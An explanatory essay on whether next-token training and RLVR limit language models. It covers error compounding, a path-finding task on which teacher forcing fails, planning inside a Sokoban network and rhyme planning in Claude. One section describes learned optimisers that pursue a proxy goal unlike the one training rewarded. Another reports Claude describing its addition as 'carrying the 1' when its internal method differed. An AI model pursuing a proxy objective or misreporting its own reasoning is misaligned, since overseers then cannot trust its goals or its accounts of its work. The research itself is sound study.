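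Even if both assumptions hold, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on length. The length at which half of all answers are entirely correct is about 0.69 divided by *e*, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. The conclusion that long answers are hopeless also requires evidence that *e* can't get small enough, which the formula doesn't provide.

LeCun's formula also assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every token, and this assumption matters more than independence. By the chain rule, the probability of getting every token right is always the product of (1 − *e*) over the tokens, where each *e* is the chance of an error given that all earlier tokens are right. The formula follows if *e* is constant, but there is little reason to expect that. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model might well get the last word wrong but is unlikely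 to get "of" wrong.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, turn this into a rival formula. They divide the tokens into *k* key ones, which depend on distant context or on facts, and the rest, whose error rate they expect to fall towards zero as context builds up:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If *k* stops growing once an answer has made its important decisions, then extra length costs nothing.

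Arbuzov and colleagues haven't shown that *k* grows more slowly than *n*. The most direct measurement they cite is from Fang and colleagues (2024), who found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, *k* grows in proportion to *n* and the decline is still exponential. Concentrating the same errors on fewer tokens doesn't help either. A 1% error rate over 500 tokens means five expected errors. If all of them fall on 45 key tokens, the probability of a perfect answer is 0.5%, slightly lower than if they were spread evenly over all 500. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

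The weaker assumption is that errors are permanent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model writing out its working can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of ending up wrong then rises and falls again, which can't happen if errors only accumulate. The possibility of correction also affects what *e* means. "17 × 24 = 418" is a mistake, but the text can continue with "no, 408", so the wrong token hasn't put a correct final answer out of reach.

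Suppose a model makes errors at 1% of its tokens and later repairs nine out of ten of those errors. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and the share of 500-token answers that end up correct rises from 0.7% to 61%. At 5,000 tokens, that share is back to 0.7%. Correcting a fixed share of errors therefore lets a model produce longer correct answers, but accuracy still declines exponentially with length, so very long tasks require a check that catches nearly every error.

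Some formal versions measure success in a way that rules out correction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's output with a reference text of the same length, using a measure of distance that can't shrink as the two texts get longer. If an answer contains a mistake that is later corrected, it stays as far from the reference as it was at the mistake, even if its last line is right. That measure may suit a task like copying a password, but it doesn't suit a worked solution in mathematics.

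Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't always help LeCun's critics. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks errors build up faster than the simple formula predicts, and models this by letting an error at one position affect the accuracy at others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a long task various models could carry out, and found that the error rate per step rose as the task went on. When the experimenters put more mistakes into the record of earlier steps, the models did much worse on the next steps.

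That study also found that earlier mistakes did not affect recent "thinking" models in this way. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps at once. Its thinking version, R1, completed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. If LeCun's formula applied to those steps, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about one in 3,000 to have an even chance of completing 2,100. Thinking models still generate one token at a time, though people can argue about whether they count as a major redesign.

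Bachmann and Nagarajan have a different objection. They think the compounding argument assumes too much in favor of next-token training. It starts from a good next-token predictor, one that is right 99% of the time when the text so far is right, and concerns only how errors accumulate as the model generates text. Such a model may have learned a good plan and only make mistakes in carrying it out, and another program could check its steps and send it back after a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether next-token training could fail to produce a good predictor in the first place.

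### A path-finding task on which training fails

This argument meets Millière and Buckner's condition. It concerns a specific task, includes a reason why next-token training should go wrong on that task, and leads to an experiment that could have contradicted the argument.

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node. Each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the number of the central node, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the two arms are 7–31–52–18 and 7–64–9–85 and the goal is 85, the correct answer is 7, 64, 9, 85.

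The only choice comes after the central 7, where the program has to pick 64 and not 31. Each node after that has just one link leading outwards. Working backwards makes the choice easy, because 85 links back only to 9, and 9 only to 64.

Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the network predicts each token with the true previous tokens in its input, not its own guesses. When it predicts 9, its input already includes 64, so it only has to find the link that starts with 64. To predict 85, it only has to find the link that starts with 9. Looking up one link is enough for every node except the one after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

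The shortcut does harm because it removes most of the training signal for learning the backwards route. Once a network can look up links, it predicts all the later nodes correctly, so only the node after the centre still provides that signal. With five arms, guessing that node gives a loss of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, so a network that solved the task properly would still get a lower loss.

But here, unlike in the multiplication example, gradient descent has no partial successes to build on. The network has to chain several backward steps, and if any one of them is wrong, its guess is usually no better than chance. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work. Under assumptions like these, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

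They tested the prediction on small networks trained from scratch and on GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model already trained on ordinary text. They used both transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and Mamba, which has a different design. All the models trained on 200,000 graphs until they got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape and size, their accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random.

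Further tests supported the explanation. When the experimenters started the answer with a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one. When the networks wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, even those trained from scratch could solve the task. Reversed training is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the improvement came from the order of the tokens, since going backwards leaves no hard first choice.

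Bachmann and Nagarajan also kept the original order but replaced the true previous tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the networks had nothing to look up. In most cases the networks then couldn't even fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new examples.

They suspected that the problem went well beyond graphs. A novelist has to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, even if the conflict comes first in the book. They conjectured, but didn't test, that teacher forcing would lead a model to invent arbitrary conflicts and force their resolutions.

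Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. In his experiments the standard method did no better than chance, even on graphs with nine nodes. But small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the previous tokens during training, made the task learnable within ordinary teacher forcing. When the node just before the target is hidden, the network must follow two or more links to predict the target, so it trains on part of the longer route. Frydenlund concludes that the network fails because the task gives it no smaller problems to learn from, and that the broad claim about planning is unfounded or at least extremely limited. His fixes became less reliable as the graphs grew, so they don't show that next-token training handles large searches well.

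Researchers now use the task mainly to compare training methods. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that networks trained on next-token prediction performed only at chance on the original version. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tried several objectives on a graph with five arms of length five. The only one to reach perfect accuracy trained the network to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. Networks trained to predict several tokens at once failed, so looking further ahead is not enough. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports good results from training a network to predict its own next internal state, but calls them inconclusive.

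*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, presents the path-finding failure alongside evidence that ordinary language models contain representations of units larger than a token, such as people and places. These findings are compatible because a network can learn much about what lies ahead where the training text rewards it for doing so step by step, yet learn nothing about the first move on a star graph. The failure concerns networks that must answer at once, in tasks where a choice depends on later tokens and the earlier tokens reveal those later ones. If the training examples included the backwards route before the answer, each step would be easy to learn, as it is in the reversed version.

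### Accuracy that depends on how probable the answer is

The letter-counting experiment, in which GPT-4 did far better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The paper looked for effects of probability across eleven tasks.

One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a rule that is equally easy to apply to any sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Accuracy was also higher for likely answers when the task was to reverse a list of words.

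| Model and task | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| o1-preview, decoding a shift cipher | 92% | 47% |

How common the task is also mattered. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer is fluent and similar in shape to the original, as we might expect if the network recovered little of the message and filled in the rest with likely English. Some of the correct decodings may have relied on the same guesswork, which supports the sceptics' point about output.

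McCoy and colleagues compare these effects to back pain in humans. Our ancestors' spines evolved for walking on four legs, and walking upright still gives us back trouble. Someone who knew that history could have predicted bad backs, but would have been wrong to predict that humans can't walk upright. Similarly, the training objective helps predict where a model will make more errors, but it doesn't imply that the model can't do the task.

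McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects survive when developers also train a model to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they ran some of the same tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

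The performance gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the tasks got harder. For instance, o1-preview sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, except that it did better on alphabetical order when every word began with *i*. Even when its accuracy was the same, the model sometimes used more tokens on the rarer task. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

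The o1-preview percentages describe one model from 2024 and are not a good estimate for the models of 2026. The prediction that accuracy or effort will vary with the probability of the answer does carry over, and anyone can test it on a newer model. Hussain and colleagues (2025) treat work like this as a legitimate way to find out how far a model's abilities extend. McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting models hand such tasks to components that involve no probabilities, such as a module that runs Python code, might remove the effect. A short program decodes a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13, so a fair test of a current model would need to report results with and without code execution.

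## Planning and learning procedures found inside trained networks

A network trained on rewards or next-token prediction could, in principle, contain its own search procedure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that do better on the training objective. If the network it produces also searches in this way, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser (a learned optimiser, in plainer terms).

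People optimised bottle caps to keep water in, but Hubinger and colleagues don't count a bottle cap as an optimiser because it doesn't run any search itself.

A learned optimiser might also search for something other than what the training rewarded. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would get the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second network would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

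In 2019, the discussion of learned optimisers was mostly about what could happen. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces them were very poorly understood, and in some of their examples programmers had built the search into the system. They also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal.

Researchers have since looked for planning inside networks, and their evidence supports claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that the network's activations, the numbers its units produce on a given input, contain information about the future. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information to choose what to do. The strongest is that it searches. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or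 partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

It's easy to mistake the weak claim that a model's future tokens can be predicted from its activations for the stronger claim that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone could probably predict many of its future tokens from its activations, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

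### Learning with frozen weights

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) described networks that could keep learning new tasks after their weights had stopped changing.

Both used recurrent networks, which carry some of their activations from one time step to the next as a kind of memory. They trained each network on many tasks and gave it the latest reward as an input. In the Breakout example, only the training software received the reward. Here the network received it too and could respond to it directly.

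Suppose each episode gives the network 100 pulls on a new pair of slot machines. One machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better one is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A network that always pulls the left lever wins 50 times on average. A network that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss chooses the better machine 90% of the time from the second pull onwards, and wins about 82 times on average. The policy gradient favours actions from high-scoring episodes, so it can push the weights towards this rule.

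With its weights frozen, the network plays two slot machines it has never seen. Its first pull is a guess, but most of its later pulls are on the better machine. It learns which machine is better through changes in its memory alone.

According to *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a network trained in this way runs a learning procedure separate from the one that set its weights. The two can learn at very different speeds and explore in different ways. In the slot machine example, policy-gradient training might take thousands of episodes, while the rule it produces adapts after one pull. Duan and colleagues called the training procedure the slow algorithm and the learned one the fast algorithm. On small problems, their networks did nearly as well on new tasks as algorithms that people had designed and proved optimal in some sense.

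The fast algorithm, the win-and-repeat rule, suits the tasks that the network trained on because one machine is much better than the other. If the machines paid out 60% and 50% of the time, the same rule would choose the better one only about 56% of the time in the long run.

This rule also isn't a learned optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't compare options against an objective. But it is a counterexample to the claims that a network with fixed weights can't learn anything new and that a policy gradient can only make old behaviour more likely.

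### A network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence for planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner usually stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban using a policy gradient with a baseline. They didn't program in any search or tell the network how boxes move. The network, called a DRC, is recurrent, and its memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that most later work studied, each square has 32 channels of memory in each of three layers, and the network runs through all three layers three times before every move. On each pass, information can spread from a square to its neighbours.

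Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, testing whether the network could solve new levels, learn from few examples and benefit from extra computing time. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an earlier network designed to plan by simulating future moves. The newer network was trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

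In a test of whether extra thinking time helps, the agent had to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network saw the same picture throughout, yet its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A policy that only matched pictures to moves would have gained nothing from the wait.

### What the probes read and what the interventions changed

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) pointed out that behaviour that looks like planning could come from some other mechanism. They therefore looked inside a DRC with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations.

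The probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 memory values for that square in one layer and had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, which shows that the network contained information about future moves.

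Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a detour replaced an early path that turned out to be blocked. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more closely.

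To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers made 400 levels from 50 handmade designs, half to test where the agent walked and half to test where it pushed a box. Each level had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. In the network's memory, the researchers added the pattern that the probe classified as "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with patterns from untrained probes.

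| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these plans, at least on simple levels made for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI ran a similar test in 2024 on hard levels from the standard set. Their probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. However, their attempts to change a box's direction succeeded only 49% of the time, and their attempts to change the agent's own direction succeeded 7% of the time.

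This seems to be partly because the network avoided changes that would obviously trap a box. When the experimenters tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 82%. When they forced a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The plan for the boxes strongly affects behaviour, but the network keeps revising it, so a single edit may not last.

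Taufeeque and colleagues also found that in levels the network could solve only with six extra thinking steps, it normally pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps let it develop a longer plan before making an irreversible move.

The network had also learned to get this time on its own. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching any box, even though every step carried a 0.1-point penalty. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the experimenters retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it often did that instead of circling. The circles probably survived training because finishing a level earned 10 points, far more than the penalty for a few wasted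 steps.

### Whether the Sokoban network searches

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search. They found no sign that it represented several plans at once or estimated the value of each. The levels on which it needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions.

Some of the same researchers later studied the network's weights in detail and changed their minds. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan from the network's memory without a probe. The memory has 96 channels, and each one is a map of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

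The network builds a plan in these maps over several passes. It first marks possible moves next to the boxes and targets. Weights connecting neighbouring squares then extend each path, forward from a box or backward from a target. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back from the wall and erases the path, so that another route can replace it. If a box could go either down or right from the same square, the channels for those two moves suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

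Several experiments support this account. Erasing the stored values in the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing those in the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the network's memory at first, but soon only one remained. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

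Like the derivation of REINFORCE, the label "model-free" describes only the training procedure. These weights contain part of a model of the game. They encode which square a push leads to and that a box can't go through a wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a learned optimiser that acts as an agent. The evidence for search is fairly strong, because the network generates alternative routes, rejects blocked ones and chooses among the rest. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. The values in the path channels work somewhat like scores, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the training reward penalised every step, and these values don't measure a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because that path connects the box to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take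 the longer path.

The network arguably falls short of Hubinger and colleagues' full definition. Either way, it was optimised for a reward that includes a penalty for each step, and the procedure it learned includes no such penalty, though the difference happens to be harmless here.

We should also be careful about generalising from this network, because its memory is laid out like the game board and it repeats its calculations before each move, and both features make planning on a grid easier to learn. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

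### A board inside Othello-GPT

The first well-known evidence of this kind for next-token training also came from a board game. In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

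Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that a probe would read a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on that board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes could read the board if they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

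The network therefore contained information about the board and used it. These experiments don't show any search, and the task didn't require it. Many of the training games consisted of random legal moves, so looking ahead would not have helped the network predict those moves.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. Next-token training can favour preparing early, even though the model outputs one token at a time. A transformer's later predictions use activations computed at earlier tokens, so gradient descent can adjust the computation at the start of a line to reduce the loss at the end.

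In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the procedures inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. A single unit in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce much of the model's internal calculation with 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. By tracing how features affect one another, the researchers could guess how the model produced a word, and they then tested the guess by changing activations in the original model.

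Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later helped to produce "rabbit". The researchers had expected features for rhyme and meaning to combine only at the last moment.

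To test whether this was a plan, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at different tokens, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

The planned word also affected the words the model wrote before it. The model's original line compared hunger to a starving rabbit, and the "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model led up to "habit" instead, with different words that suited it.

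They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a sensible line around the word. After a first line about rain that ended in "fall", inserting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green." The line makes sense, but the inserted word overrode the rhyme with "fall".

The experiment shows that information about the last word was present at the newline and that the model used it. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show that the model drafted different lines and compared them, as it would in a search.

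The 70% figure measures how often the model followed a plan that the researchers had inserted, so it is weak evidence of how often the model makes plans itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model had improvised in the others or planned in a way their features didn't capture. They also say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

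### Attempts to find the same thing in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment because both Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. Several groups looked for similar planning in open models in 2026, with mixed results.

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study) say that a model plans only if a representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to write something suitable before it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning.

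The first test used a very short plan. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family always chose "a" in such sentences, while the 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for words like "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made the correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them in cases that a model had got wrong often fixed the mistake, even in some of the smaller models.

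Hanna and Ameisen also considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature just happened to push directly towards "an". When they prevented the feature from acting through other features, its effect became much weaker, so the direct push couldn't explain most of the result.

The researchers found much less planning when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. These larger models often identified a rhyme before they had to write it, but seldom far ahead, and the researchers found no backward planning. The Qwen-3 models could evidently write couplets without the mechanism that Lindsey's team found in Claude.

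*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) most clearly distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it uses. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The larger models had noticeably more information about the rhyme at the newline than at the words just after it. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the newline. With probes alone, a researcher might have concluded that the largest model in every family was planning.

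*What's the plan?* (2026), an unrelated paper with a similar title, found more evidence of planning. Altering activations at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model tested. Altering them at the newline worked only in some models, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even the smallest models showed signs of planning, and the signs were stronger in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

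The result at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than the result at the newline. Any model that rhymes needs to identify the sound to match, and it could retrieve that sound from the previous line only when it reaches the end of the current one. Altering the stored sound could therefore change the rhyme even if the model doesn't choose the rhyming word in advance.

The results in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) cast the most doubt on planning. Jacopin tested four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he inserted a new word's features at the newline, the model usually wrote that word immediately. In one set of 720 lines, the inserted word came first in 703, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. He then replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared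 with 4 when he changed nothing.

In Jacopin's models, interventions worked best at the last token before the rhyme. Random features also had their greatest effect there, though that effect was usually far smaller. An intervention may therefore have the most effect at a position just because it is closest to the output, so a strong effect there doesn't prove that the model made a decision at that position.

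Jacopin calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". His models were very small, and his method selected features that directly promote a rhyming word, so it could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Together, the 2026 results suggest that planning a rhyme at the newline does happen, but is far from universal and is more likely in larger models. We can't infer from them how common it is in the much larger commercial models of 2026.

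### Networks made of local rules

Other researchers have found that networks rely on many shallow rules where we might have expected one general method. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another group looks up the last digit of a sum when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and gets 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

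This method resembles the partial solutions to 17 × 24 described earlier. It also works on sums that look unlike the training examples. The same last-digit feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time. It was also active in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before the journal was founded gives the year of publication.

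Othello-GPT may work in a similar way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on LessWrong, reports that many of the network's units follow narrow rules about a few squares and the latest move. On this view, the network works out the state of the board by combining many such rules, without any compact version of the rules of Othello.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the principle behind its data. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had based its predictions on Newton's law of gravity should have adapted easily. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a formula that looked nothing like Newton's, and the formula changed when the researchers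 used a different sample of solar systems.

Vafa's team also tested networks trained on Othello, and found that these tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. This is compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that a network uses information about the board to predict legal moves. A network can do that without relying on the full board when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa's team tested.

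Evidence that a network uses local rules counts against the claim that it has learned a simple general law, but it doesn't rule out planning. The Sokoban network also consists largely of local rules. Each of its path-extending weights connects a square only to nearby squares, and no single weight resembles a plan. The plan forms when the network applies these rules across the whole board several times before each move.

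The local rules limit how far the network can plan. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and gave it simple levels with one long zigzag path. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however much time it had to compute. In their 2025 study, they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which made long paths more stable, and the network solved a level 40 squares wide.

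## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a language model

Developers usually improve a language model's mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. Many researchers think that RLVR adds no abilities. They argue that a policy-gradient update can only raise the probability of answers that the model produces in training, so it makes the base model's good answers more frequent and never supplies new ones. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning and search advertising, likewise describes RLVR as making a model's existing correct solutions more likely rather than finding new ones.

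The update rule supports the argument, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. But to conclude that training added nothing, we also need a way to tell which answers the base model already had.

### Sampling the base model many times

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, so

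$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92% on that problem. A benchmark score is the average over the benchmark's problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures, using starting models that already had some other fine-tuning.

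The trained models were well ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on a separate benchmark, MATH500.

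| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The early differences in pass@256 are tiny. Of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three left pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test slightly above the base model's. The decline with longer GRPO training is clearer.

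They also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. Finally, they found that the base model already assigned fairly high probability to trained-model answers on two AIME problems.

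Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They limited the claim to current methods and suggested that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do more. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k well above the base model's.

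### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When *k* is large, a model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It counts an answer only if the written reasoning (the chain of thought) is also correct. They used a smaller language model to grade the reasoning and checked some of the grades by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

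Rewarding only the final answer can still improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use valid reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with valid reasoning score 0.64 above this on average, and flawed ones 0.16 below, so GRPO tends to make valid reasoning more likely. It still reinforces any flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer.

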